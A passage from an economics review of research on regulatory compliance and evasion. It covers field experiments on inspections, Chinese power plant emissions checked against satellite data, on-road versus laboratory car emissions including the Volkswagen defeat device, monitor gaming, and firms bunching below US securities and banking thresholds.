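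Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experimental results. They also found that the board had poor information about which plants were polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

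A regulator can also choose its targets based on their past behavior. In 1988, Winston Harrington proposed dividing firms into a lenient group and a strict group. Firms caught violating in the lenient group move to the strict one, and firms found complying in the strict group have a chance of moving back. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested this scheme on 114 undergraduates at Purdue University. In each round, a student either paid the cost of complying or risked a fine.

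Students faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars in the lenient group, and a 50% chance and a fine of 300 in the strict group. A student in the strict group who passed an inspection returned to the lenient group with a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

Suppose complying costs 200 per round. The expected fine in the strict group is 0.5 × 300 = 150, so a student who thinks only about the current round should violate. But complying can also return the student to the lenient group, where the expected fine is only 10. The game had a 90% chance of continuing after each round. If the probability of release after a clean inspection is 90%, complying until release and then violating in the lenient group has a total expected cost of about 880 in the model, compared with 1,500 for always violating. If the probability of release is only 10%, complying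 until release and then violating costs about 1,740, so always violating is cheaper.

The model therefore predicts that students in the strict group will never violate when release is likely and always violate when it is unlikely. They violated in 37% of rounds when release was likely and 49% when it was unlikely. A higher chance of release improved compliance, but by much less than predicted.

Easy release also put more students in the lenient group, where they violated in almost 90% of rounds at this compliance cost. Across both groups, students violated in 70% of rounds when release was easy and 58% when it was hard. Hard release kept more students under close supervision, but at the experiment's inspection rates it would take about 43 inspections per 100 decisions, compared with 31 under easy release. Compliance rose roughly in proportion to inspections.

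### When firms learn how inspectors work

Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries service to test ways of enforcing the 2015 ban in open-air markets across five regions. Vendors there travel together between markets on a weekly route called a circuit. A lottery assigned inspections to 83 of the 106 circuits. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

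The researchers varied the timing and frequency of inspections. Inspectors visited some circuits on a fixed weekly schedule and others on changing days. Separately, they visited some circuits once a week and others more often. To find out what vendors were really selling, 29 mystery shoppers made about 900 visits and asked for hake even when none was on display. The shoppers did not know which markets were due for inspections, and the inspectors did not know about the study.

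Vendors found two ways around the inspectors. Some kept hake out of sight, often in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban, because inspectors were more lenient about frozen fish. Many of these vendors told the shoppers that the fish was actually fresh. After inspections began, the shoppers found neither practice in untreated markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were hiding it or passing it off as frozen.

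A simple example shows how inspections can both deter vendors and teach them to cheat. Suppose selling hake earns a vendor $40 a day, the fine is $200 and hiding the fish costs $5. If she expects an inspection on 10% of days, selling openly earns her 40 − 20 = $20 a day on average. After several visits she raises her estimate to 30%. Selling openly would now lose her $20 a day, so she stops. But the visits have also taught her where inspectors look. Once hiding lets her escape the fine half the time, her expected profit is

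40 − 5 − (0.3 × 0.5 × 200) = $5

and she starts selling again.

**Table 7. Change in the share of stalls selling hake, relative to untreated markets**

| Treatment | What the shoppers could buy | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections only | Fresh hake on display | −18 | −34 to −2 |
| Inspections only | Any hake, including hidden or "frozen" | −13 | −30 to +4 |
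| Inspections on a fixed schedule | Any hake | −6 | −22 to +10 |
| Inspections on changing days | Any hake | −19 | −38 to −1 |
| More than one inspection a week | Any hake | −7 | −26 to +12 |
| One inspection a week | Any hake | −16 | −34 to +1 |
| Information campaign only | Any hake | −13 | −28 to +1 |

Inspections clearly reduced open sales of fish, but their effect on total sales is less certain. A regulator who counted only the fish on display would probably have overestimated the benefit.

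Unpredictable inspections worked better than predictable ones (p = 0.036). Vendors seem to have learned which of their markets the inspectors visited and sold hake at the others. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect, because the fisheries service chose which markets to inspect within a circuit and they were not selected at random.

The evidence that frequent inspections backfired is much weaker. The estimated effect was smaller with more visits, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). The two schedules had similar effects early in the month, but by the end vendors who received more visits were selling more hake. That pattern fits Heyes's prediction that the gains from frequent inspections fade as firms adapt, but Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak had not specified their tests of learning in advance. In their simulations, frequent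 inspections become the better policy again once vendors have little left to learn, though a one-month ban is too short to test this.

The fisheries service also ran an information campaign in randomly chosen areas, using letters, flyers and posters to ask people not to buy hake in September. The campaign reduced total sales by about as much as inspections did, and vendors exposed only to the campaign did not hide or "freeze" any fish. Hiding hake from inspectors does not help a vendor sell it to customers who no longer want it. The government later expanded the campaign.

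### Inspections that lead firms to register

Many small businesses in developing countries do not register with the authorities. Governments have tried making registration easier, with limited results. Enforcement has worked better, according to a review published by CEPR, a network of economists.

In Peru, Alcázar, Andrade and Jaramillo ran a randomised trial in which municipal inspectors visited 577 firms. About a quarter of the firms that were inspected because of the trial then registered. In Brazil, Andrade, Bruhn and McKenzie assigned inspectors to firms at random and found that an actual visit raised the registration rate by 21 to 27 percentage points.

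Inspectors in both countries had trouble finding some firms. The Brazilian estimate is the effect of a completed visit, so the effect of sending an inspector is smaller. For example, if inspectors could find only half of the firms, sending them out would raise registration by about 10 to 14 points. The trials also can't show how the firms that inspectors never found would have responded to a visit.

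A registered firm can still employ workers off the books or understate its sales. In a Chilean experiment by Pomeranz, which CEPR also describes, the tax authority sent randomly selected firms a letter designed to make an audit seem more likely, and median declared income rose by 12%. The increase came mainly from firms that sell to final consumers. Sales between businesses already left a paper trail that the authority could check, so the letter added less to the risk those sellers faced.

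### Raising the cost of compliance

Cason and Gangadharan's experiment came closest to testing a stricter standard. They varied the cost of complying while keeping fines and inspection rates fixed, much as a government might tighten a rule without strengthening enforcement.

**Table 8. Share of decisions in the strict group that were violations**

| Cost of complying | Release likely (90%) | Release unlikely (10%) |
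|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 22% |
| 200 | 37% | 49% |
| 375 | 64% | 81% |

Violations more than tripled as the cost of complying rose from 100 to 375. This supports the prediction that fewer firms will comply with a more expensive rule if the expected penalty stays the same. However, the students could only comply or violate, so the experiment can't test whether a stricter rule makes violators reduce their effort, file false reports or move elsewhere. The stakes were also small, with median earnings of $12.75.

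Violations rose gradually as violating became cheaper, even though every student in a given treatment faced the same costs. The model had predicted that students would switch abruptly from always complying to always violating. Cason and Gangadharan found that risk aversion did not explain the gradual rise. The results fitted a model in which people sometimes choose the worse option, but less often when the mistake would cost them more.

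## Tightened standards checked against independent measurements

The experiments in the previous section mostly varied enforcement. To learn what happens when a government tightens the standard itself, researchers have to study real rule changes, and they need independent measurements, which they have taken from satellites, fuel meters inside cars, foreign customs records and loan defaults.

### Sulphur limits at Chinese coal plants

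After weeks of severe smog in January 2013, China's central government brought forward tougher limits for power plants, which existing coal plants had to meet by 1 July 2014. Across most of the country, the limit on sulphur dioxide (SO2), a gas that harms the lungs and helps form fine particles, fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of stack gas. In "key regions", the polluted, populous areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta, it fell from 400 to 50.

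Plants measured their own emissions with monitors in their smokestacks and uploaded hourly readings to public websites. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) used readings from 256 plants in four provinces and compared some of them with measurements from a NASA satellite. The satellite measures all the SO2 in a column of air and can't separate a plant's emissions from its neighbours', so the comparison included only 35 relatively isolated plants. Each accounted for at least half of the power plant capacity within 35 kilometres.

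For the stack readings and the satellite readings separately, they estimated

ln(SO2) = α × (after the deadline) + plant-and-year effects + calendar-month effects

with extra controls for weather in the satellite version. α is the change at the deadline. Each plant has its own baseline for each year, so α comes from comparing the first and second halves of 2014, after removing the usual seasonal pattern. If the stack readings were accurate, α should be negative in both datasets.

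**Table 9. Change in SO2 after the deadline at isolated plants**

| Region | New limit (mg/m³) | Plants' reports | Satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder limit | 200 | −32.5 log points (a 28% fall) | −20.8 log points (a 19% fall) |
| Toughest limit (key regions) | 50 | −50.9 log points (a 40% fall) | +0.4 log points (no clear change) |

Karplus and colleagues report the log points as percentages. The two are nearly equal for small changes, but log points overstate large falls, so the table gives both.

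Satellite readings should fall by less than stack readings even if every plant reports accurately, because other sources also emit SO2. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70% of the nearby capacity, satellite and stack readings in the milder regions fell by almost the same amount, about 27 log points. This is good evidence that the method works and that most plants there cut their emissions.

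In the key regions, the satellite readings would have fallen by about 33 log points if they had tracked the reports as closely as they did elsewhere. The 95% confidence interval for the actual change runs from about −20 to +20, which excludes a fall that large. However, the fall in the reports is also uncertain, with an interval from about 4 to 98 log points. The key regions also supplied only 190 of the 901 monthly observations, which would come from only seven or eight plants if plants there appeared in the data as often as the others.

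As a falsification test, the researchers repeated the analysis with a false deadline of July 2015, when no limit changed. The pollution that plants reported did not fall. The satellite estimate was −13 log points, which was not statistically significant but was not far from the −18 they found for all isolated plants at the real deadline. The test therefore supports the finding about the reports more strongly than the one about the satellite readings.

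False reporting is one explanation for the mismatch in the key regions, and Karplus and colleagues call it plausible. They also considered several others:

- Nearby factories might have polluted more and cancelled out the plants' cuts. Other factories within 35 kilometres reported no such increase, although those figures also came from the factories' own monitors.
- Heating boilers might have distorted the results. Leaving out the winter months made little difference.
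- Plants might have shifted production to dirtier boilers that had no monitors. Every reading would then be accurate, but total emissions would not fall as the readings implied. The researchers could not rule this out.

In *Tracking emissions in China*, an account of the study published by MIT, Stauffer adds that plants may have monitored only a few of their stacks or switched off monitors when emissions were high. Plants in the key regions reported much better compliance after gaps in their data, which lasted 19 days on average, while plants in regions with milder standards reported little change. The penalties also encouraged false reports, since China had historically punished falsified data less severely than excess emissions.

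Reported compliance in the key regions fell from 100% of hours to about 50%. Much of this drop came from the lower limit itself, because plants there had averaged 89 milligrams before the deadline, well above the new limit of 50. In the regions with the milder standard, the average plant didn't need a large cut. Plants there had averaged 170, already below their new limit of 200, and their reported compliance was close to 100% by early 2015.

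Even in the key regions, plants reported violations half the time, so they were not simply inventing compliant figures. Small, old plants complied least, probably because they found it hard or expensive to fit the necessary equipment. Karplus told Stauffer that plants could be "both manipulating their data and complying less", and suggested pairing deep cuts with longer deadlines.

China has since strengthened its checks. Tang, Xue and colleagues (2020), in *Air pollution emissions from Chinese power plants*, describe random on-site inspections at least every quarter and criminal punishment for manipulating data. Their estimate of national SO2 emissions from power plants, based on the stack readings, was 55% to 70% below earlier estimates. Plants had become cleaner in the meantime, but the new figure depends on the plants' own monitors, and Tang and colleagues still want outside checks such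 as measurements from aircraft.

### European cars in the laboratory and on the road

The European Union has repeatedly tightened its emissions limits for cars, and for many years carmakers had to meet them only in a laboratory. Researchers could later compare the laboratory results with emissions on the road.

Early limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and come mainly from diesel engines, achieved very little. *Real-world Vehicle Emissions* (Ligterink, 2017) reports that emissions on the road stayed roughly constant between the Euro 1 and Euro 5 standards, while the limit fell by a factor of five.

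The next step, from Euro 5 to Euro 6, lowered the limit for diesel cars from 180 to 80 milligrams per kilometre. In a comparison by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, Euro 5 cars emitted 4.1 times their limit on the road and Euro 6 cars 4.5 times theirs. Only 10% of the Euro 6 cars in the comparison would have met their limit. Emissions per kilometre still roughly halved, from 738 milligrams (4.1 × 180) to 360 (4.5 × 80), even though the newer cars exceeded their limit by a slightly larger multiple. The size of that improvement depends on which cars the researchers tested. Another ICCT report, which Zemo Partnership's *On-road NOx emissions exceed Euro 6 limits by 7 times* (2017) summarises, would put Euro 6 cars at about 560 milligrams, an improvement of only about a quarter.

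Trucks did much better than diesel cars. The average heavy-duty engine stayed below its NOx limit on the road, according to CleanTechnica's *Euro 6 Diesel Cars Emit NOx At Double Rate Of Modern Trucks* (2017). Muncrief (2017), in an ICCT briefing, attributes much of the difference to testing rules, which already required truck makers, but not carmakers, to pass on-road tests with portable equipment. The comparison suggests that diesel engines could meet a strict limit when regulators measured them in normal use, though it is not a controlled one, since trucks have more room for pollution controls and cost far more.

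The EU began to phase in road tests for cars in 2016. According to the ICCT (2016), new models could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later 1.5 times. The laboratory limit for a diesel car was 80 milligrams, so the road limits were 168 and 120. For cars that actually emit 360 milligrams or more, 168 on the road is much harder to meet than 80 in a laboratory, even though it is nominally a looser limit.

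Carbon dioxide (CO2) followed a similar pattern. Since 2009, the EU has limited the average CO2 emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, and it judges compliance by official test values. In 2001, cars emitted 4% more on the road than in the official test. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), the latest ICCT study, puts the gap at about 37% by 2016. The EU introduced a more realistic test in 2017, and the gap fell to about 8% in 2018 but then began to widen again.

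**Table 10. Change in average CO2 emissions of new European cars**

| Cars and period | Official test | Estimated on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Combustion and hybrid cars, 2009–2022 | −19.5% | −5.8% |
| All cars, 2018–2023 | −28% | −15% |
| All except zero-emission cars, 2018–2023 | −16% | −1% |

The first row comes from ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2024), which relied on fuel records that German drivers posted on a website. Díaz and colleagues also used data from about 8 million vehicles with the fuel meters that the EU has required in new cars since 2021. The meters showed a 19% gap for combustion cars in 2023, higher than the drivers' records did. The meter data covered only 13% of the combustion cars registered that year, so the trend is less certain than the existence of the gap.

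Nearly all of the recent improvement in on-road emissions came from rising sales of battery-electric cars. These cars have no tailpipe emissions in the laboratory or on the road, so a carmaker that sells more of them can't gain from a lenient test. The official test for plug-in hybrids, however, overestimates how much people drive them on electricity, and in 2023 they emitted about five times their official value. A carmaker could therefore meet its CO2 target by selling plug-in hybrids that drivers mostly ran on petrol.

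Most of the gap between cars' CO2 emissions in official tests and on the road probably involved no crime. The old test left carmakers many choices about how to prepare a car, and a manufacturer that used them all to lower its results was engaging in avoision, which falls between legal avoidance and illegal evasion.

Volkswagen broke the law outright by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an official test and switched the NOx controls fully on. On the road, the software turned the controls down. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, fitted portable equipment to diesel cars in the United States and found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the case public in September 2015, and Volkswagen acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

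The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. It admitted that supervisors turned to the software after realising they could not design a diesel engine that met stricter American limits due in 2007 and attracted enough buyers. This is unusually direct evidence that a tighter standard led a firm to cheat, but one case cannot show how common such cheating is. ICCT's *Reassessment of excess NOx from European diesel cars* found that more than 200 vehicle models exceeded its threshold for suspicious emissions. High emissions alone do not prove a car contains illegal software, because a legal but badly designed system can also perform poorly outside the laboratory.

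### When polluters know the monitoring schedule

Volkswagen used software to recognise when its cars were being tested, but anyone could look up when some American air monitors would be sampling. The EPA requires counties to keep particle pollution below national standards. To save money, it lets many monitoring sites sample only once every six days, on dates that it publishes a year ahead. The EPA estimated that a site cost about $21,000 a year on this schedule, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling.

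In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure air pollution around 1,193 of these sites on every day of the cycle. Pollution was 1.6% higher on days without sampling. Factories, traffic and weather have no natural six-day rhythm, so the sampling schedule is the likely cause. Zou found no such difference around sites that sampled every day. At 490 sites that closed, a 2.1% gap disappeared after monitoring ended because the air got dirtier on the former sampling days, so someone had been reducing pollution on those days and not just moving it to others.

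The gap was larger when a county was closer to violating the standard. It exceeded 7% when average pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and was close to zero when the air had been clean. The standard did not change in this comparison, but a county near the limit is in much the same position as one whose limit has just been lowered.

Local governments may have coordinated some of this. They can issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to issue one on a sampling day. The increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings can explain only a small part of the gap. Sites that sampled every three days had a gap of less than 0.3%, which could be due to chance. Sampling twice as often may therefore remove most of the problem, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of those sites.

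A local agency can also switch its monitor off. In *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether more than 1,300 American monitors stopped working more often on days when local governments expected bad air. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City sampled 33% less often on such days. Most of the monitors they tested were not in these clusters.

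### When officials influence the monitor

Chinese city leaders have a stronger motive to interfere, because their promotion depends partly on meeting environmental targets. Between 2015 and mid-2017, US embassies and consulates in five cities ran their own monitors for fine particles. Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, looked for hours when readings from the city stations broke from their usual relationship with those from the American monitor. They found 1,390 such hours, about 40% more than expected by chance. The Chinese figure was too low in 68% of them, and low figures were more likely when the air was very dirty. Shanghai had no more of these hours than expected by chance.

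They checked the method on pairs of stations in Taiwan, where it raised no false alarms, and on two Chinese cities where officials had been caught tampering, where it detected the tampering. The suspicious hours were a small fraction of the roughly 101,000 in the data. Average particle levels at the American monitors also fell by more than 25% between 2013 and 2017, which confirms that the air improved even while officials misreported some of the worst hours.

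In 2016, the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. Cities could not hire or pay their own monitors, but they could still give the same firms other work. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that the probability of a city awarding a contract to the firm that monitored it rose by 16.6 percentage points after the reform, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted.

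After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, while satellite readings did not change. The city also took fewer enforcement actions over air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a station. In cities with these contracts, Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement. Cities did not sign contracts at random, so the timing may partly reflect other changes. Still, the finding suggests that monitors who are assigned centrally and paid from a central fund may not stay independent if the party they monitor can offer them other business. The audit reform in Gujarat was not designed to test for this weakness.

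### Tariffs and bank capital

Pollution is not the only field where another party's records reveal what a firm left out. When goods travel from Hong Kong to mainland China, customs officials on both sides record them. The importer owes tax only on the Chinese side, so it has a reason to understate the shipment there. Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, calculated for each type of product

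evasion gap = ln(exports that Hong Kong recorded) − ln(imports that China recorded)

and compared the gap with the Chinese tax rate, meaning tariff plus value-added tax. Each extra percentage point of tax went with a gap about 3% larger. At that rate, if two products have the same exports on Hong Kong's books and one faces a tax 10 points higher, China will record about 26% less of it.

The gap for a product was also larger when similar products were taxed less. Importers were apparently relabelling highly taxed goods as similar goods with a lower rate, as well as understating their value. Fisman and Wei mainly compared different products, so other differences between highly taxed and lightly taxed goods could explain some of the pattern, but the link with the tax on similar products is harder to explain without evasion.

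Bank regulation is a closer parallel to rules that let a company calculate its own risk. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, to absorb losses. Rules that Germany introduced in 2007 let large banks use their own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compared these estimates with what borrowers later did. Banks systematically understated the risk of loans under the new approach, and banks with more to gain understated it more. Banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests they knew about the unreported risk. If they had made an honest modelling error, they would probably have charged too little as well.

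*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared banks' trading losses with the risk they had reported. Each bank reports a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100, or about two or three days a year. A bank whose losses exceed that figure much more often has probably underreported its risk. When a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded the reported figure more often in the following quarter, especially when the whole financial system was under stress. Turbulent markets could both reduce capital and cause unexpected losses, so the paper also used a feature of the rules that makes underreporting more valuable for some banks than for others. This test also suggested that banks underreported risk when they had more to gain from it.

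The two banking studies show that reports became less accurate when the firm writing them had more to gain, which is also the most likely interpretation of the Chinese power plant data. Neither banking study measures the effect of a stricter standard.

### Evidence that enforcement works

Research on enforcement suggests that regulated firms usually respond to pressure by complying more, not by falsifying their figures as these studies might suggest. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed the evidence on pollution control, most of it American, and found that inspections and penalties consistently reduced later violations, both at the plant that received them and at other plants. Emissions also fell.

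Some plants that already complied cut their emissions further after regulators fined a plant nearby, according to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012), a summary of the review. If a plant's emissions fluctuate, its operator may want a wider safety margin once a fine seems more likely. The simple theory of compliance does not predict these further cuts, because it assumes that a firm below the limit gains nothing from them. A study that counted only violations would miss them.

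Plants self-report much of the American data on water pollution, so some of the measured improvement could reflect better concealment. More enforcement could also make reports more honest, in which case the data would understate the improvement. Alm and Shimshack's later survey, *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* (2014), also covers tax and workplace safety. They agree that enforcement deters violations but conclude that deterrence can't fully explain how firms behave.

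The two bodies of research are compatible because they mostly examine different kinds of strictness. Gray and Shimshack reviewed what happens when regulators enforce a given standard harder. In the Chinese key regions and at Volkswagen, governments made the standard much stricter while their checks on reports stayed weak. Where Chinese plants faced a more achievable limit, satellite measurements confirmed most of the improvement they reported.

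Comparisons between countries often confuse the strictness of laws with how hard they are enforced. Kanbur and Ronconi collected data on labour inspectors in 197 countries and territories, and on the penalties for paying less than the minimum wage in 187. They ranked countries by the strictness of their employment laws and by how hard they enforced them. A country 10 places higher for strictness was, on average, about 5 places lower for enforcement. Venezuela and Angola, for example, have protective labour laws and little enforcement, while Canada and New Zealand have less protective laws and enforce them more.

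A researcher who compared only the written laws could therefore find more noncompliance in countries with stricter laws and blame the strictness, when the cause might be weak enforcement. The same problem affects estimates of what regulation costs. An influential 2004 study by Botero and colleagues linked stricter labour laws to worse labour market outcomes. When Kanbur and Ronconi repeated its analysis and added a measure of enforcement, the links tended to disappear.

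The direction of the bias may differ between fields. Immordino and Pagano found stricter environmental standards in richer and less corrupt countries, which can probably also enforce them better. Comparing countries by their written laws would therefore tend to make strict environmental standards look more effective than they are.

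## Firms that stay just below regulatory thresholds

Many financial rules apply only to firms above a certain size, so a firm can avoid them by staying just below the threshold. This reduces the number of firms the rules cover but does not lower the compliance rate. A coal plant near Beijing, by contrast, could not choose whether the new sulphur limit applied to it.

### Measuring bunching

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, requires public companies to have an outside auditor attest to their internal financial controls. Companies with a public float below $75 million have never had to do this. Public float is the market value of the shares held by outsiders, which excludes those of managers, directors and large shareholders. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*,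 collected floats from companies' annual filings for 1993 to 2015 and estimated how many companies stayed below the line because of the rule. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sort the companies by size. Dharmapala grouped floats between $50 million and $150 million into bins $1 million wide, with one observation per company per year.
2. Estimate how many observations each bin would hold without the threshold. Dharmapala fitted a smooth curve (a fifth-order polynomial) to the bins but left out those from $66 million to $83 million, where companies might be reacting to the rule. For 2003 to 2015, the curve predicts 1,121 observations between $66 million and $75 million.
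3. Subtract the prediction from the actual number. There were 1,272 observations in that range, an excess of 151.
4. Convert the excess into a distance. The curve predicts about 125 observations for each $1 million of float (1,121 ÷ 9), and 151 ÷ 125 ≈ 1.2. If every company could adjust its float, those that would otherwise have had $75 million to $76.2 million moved below the line.

Companies did not bunch just below $75 million before 2003, so the rules that began to apply at that threshold probably caused the bunching. Companies above the line also had to file their reports sooner, and the method can't separate the effects of the two duties. If the extra companies below the line came from just above it, about 151 observations should be missing there, but only 56 are. When Dharmapala used the distribution from before the rule as the benchmark, scaled so that the two sides matched, the excess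 fell to 107.

To infer what a rule costs, researchers also need to know what a company gives up by staying below the threshold. Dharmapala points out that without this information, an absence of bunching could mean either that complying with the rule costs little or that changing the float costs a lot.

Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, add this missing step for three thresholds in American securities law. They found that companies reduce their float mainly by replacing shares with debt, and too much debt is costly. In the formula they use, the cost of shrinking from a natural float of z to a threshold of L is proportional to

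z × (1 − L/z)²

A company just above the threshold loses little by shrinking to get below it, while one far above loses a lot. For some company in between, shrinking costs exactly as much as complying. The amount of bunching gives an estimate of that company's size, which the formula converts into the cost of the rule.

In the working-paper version, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) estimate that the rule at the $75 million threshold costs a company $122,000 a year, and that a company with a natural float of $95 million would lose the same amount by shrinking to $75 million. By the same formula, an otherwise similar company with a natural float of $85 million would lose about $35,000 a year by shrinking, so it would shrink, while one with a natural float of $110 million would lose about $330,000, so it would comply.

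**Table 11. Estimated cost of crossing three thresholds in US securities law**

| Threshold (public float) | Years studied | What companies below it avoid | Break-even company | Cost of the rules per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 1994–2007 | Fuller disclosure | $27 million | $26,000 |
| $75 million | 2003–2007 | Internal control duties and faster filing | $95 million | $122,000 |
| $700 million (newly public companies) | 2012–2018 | Fuller disclosure, internal control audits and other duties | $838 million | $713,000 |

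The two studies disagree about how much float companies gave up to stay below $75 million. Dharmapala estimates $1.2 million, while the break-even company in Table 11 of Ewens and colleagues gave up about $20 million. Part of the difference arises because Ewens and colleagues used only the early years, when bunching was strongest. They also allowed for companies that can't adjust their float. If only one company in ten could do so, Dharmapala's 151 extra observations would mean that those companies gave up as much as $12 million each. Researchers can therefore count the excess fairly reliably, but the cost they infer from it depends heavily on their assumptions. In Dharmapala's view, Ewens and colleagues make strong assumptions, particularly that companies adjust only through debt.

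### Real changes, accounting changes and false reports

Firms can stay below a threshold by growing more slowly, by rearranging their finances or accounts without changing the business, or by reporting a false number.

Companies that stayed just below the securities thresholds seem to have adjusted mostly through their finances. Ewens and colleagues compared companies just below each threshold with those just above it, in years with and without the rule. Companies that stayed below had more debt and paid more to shareholders, but they invested as much as the others and had similar total assets. They also released more bad news in the second quarter of their financial year, but not in the third. Bad news lowers the share price, and the law measures the float in the second quarter. An earlier study by Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, which Dharmapala reviews, found that companies cut investment to stay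 below $75 million, so the effect on investment remains in dispute.

Companies have some choice in whom they count as insiders. They usually count shareholders with at least 10% of the shares, but some use 5%. If a company is worth $100 million, its managers own 16%, and two other investors own 7% each, its float is $84 million with a 10% cutoff and $70 million with a 5% cutoff. In a later study, Gao used ownership records to calculate what the floats of 716 companies should have been, and compared the results with the floats they reported. Companies that expected the audit rule to cost them more classified more of their shares as belonging to insiders. This is closer to avoision than to fraud, because the rule allows some judgment.

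Outright false reports are harder to find. Both bunching studies took floats from the companies' own filings, so any invented figures would add to the excess of firms just below the threshold but could not be told apart from real ones, much like the invented readings in Gujarat's audit reports.

### Banks near $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, applies several rules only to banks with more than $10 billion in assets. These banks face examinations by a new consumer protection agency, annual stress tests (calculations of how they would fare in a severe recession) and a cap that roughly halved the average fee on debit card payments.

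*Fear of $10 Billion* (Morgan and Yang of the New York Fed, Liberty Street Economics, 2016) looked at banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets. The share of quarterly observations below $10 billion rose from 48% in the five years or so before the Dodd-Frank Act to 77% afterwards. The paper found no such shift among slightly smaller or slightly larger banks. The chance that a bank with $9 billion to $10 billion would cross the $10 billion threshold and stay above it for a year fell from 15% to 7%.

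Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the act's thresholds expanded their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher rates on commercial loans. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, also found slower growth. Banks near $10 billion in assets took in fewer deposits and bought fewer securities, but there was no clear change in small business lending or interest rates. Ballew and colleagues note that the earlier paper's evidence on interest rates comes from syndicated loans, which several lenders make jointly and which are concentrated in the largest banks.

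The slowdown was usually temporary. Of 93 banks that reached $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Banks tended to wait below the line and then cross it by buying another bank. This makes sense if much of the cost of the new rules is fixed. A bank that grows from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion takes on every new duty for 2% more business, while one that buys a $3 billion competitor takes on the same duties for 30% more. Ballew and colleagues found that the banks bought this way were larger and riskier than usual.

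In *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, Marsh and Jacobs (2026) found the same split over a longer period. Banks near a key Dodd-Frank threshold grew slowly if they didn't merge, but those that merged grew so much that the average bank near the threshold grew faster. A study of only the first few years would have suggested that the threshold kept banks small.

Morgan and Yang point out that rules that discourage banks from growing may make the financial system safer if very large banks endanger it. A bank with $10 billion in assets is too small for this argument to apply, but it could apply at higher thresholds. So whether bunching undermines a rule depends partly on whether the quantity the law measures itself causes harm.

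### Lending lost at $250 million

Bunching worked against the purpose of the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages American banks to lend in poorer neighbourhoods. A 1995 reform set a threshold of $250 million in assets. Regulators examined banks below it every five years under a simplified test. They examined larger banks every two years, with two additional tests, and required them to disclose where they made small business loans.

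In *Strategically Staying Small*, Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022) found roughly 45 to 65 more banks a year just below the threshold than they would have expected (410 to 598 annual observations in total from 1996 to 2004). They got the lower figure by fitting a smooth curve, as Dharmapala did, and the higher one by comparing the distribution with the one from before the reform.

The study then followed banks that had $200 million to $250 million in assets in 1994, before the threshold existed. Their annual growth fell by 4.4 percentage points relative to other banks with up to $350 million in assets. The average bank in the sample grew by about 6% a year. The banks slowed their growth largely by lending less to property buyers and businesses.

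Low- and moderate-income borrowers lost the most. Banks near the threshold became 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points more likely to reject the kinds of mortgage application the act was meant to encourage, relative to their other applications. This is a sizeable increase, given that banks in the sample rejected about 13% of all applications. Cespedes and colleagues found no sign that other banks made up for the lost loans. Counties where the banks near the threshold had more branches also saw small declines in the share of small businesses and in patents granted to individual inventors, though many other things affect those figures.

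Most research finds that the act as a whole increased lending in the areas it targeted. The loss at the threshold reduced that benefit but did not cancel it. Compliance records would not have shown this loss, because a bank that stayed below $250 million and passed the simplified test was fully compliant.

### Evidence that avoidance is limited

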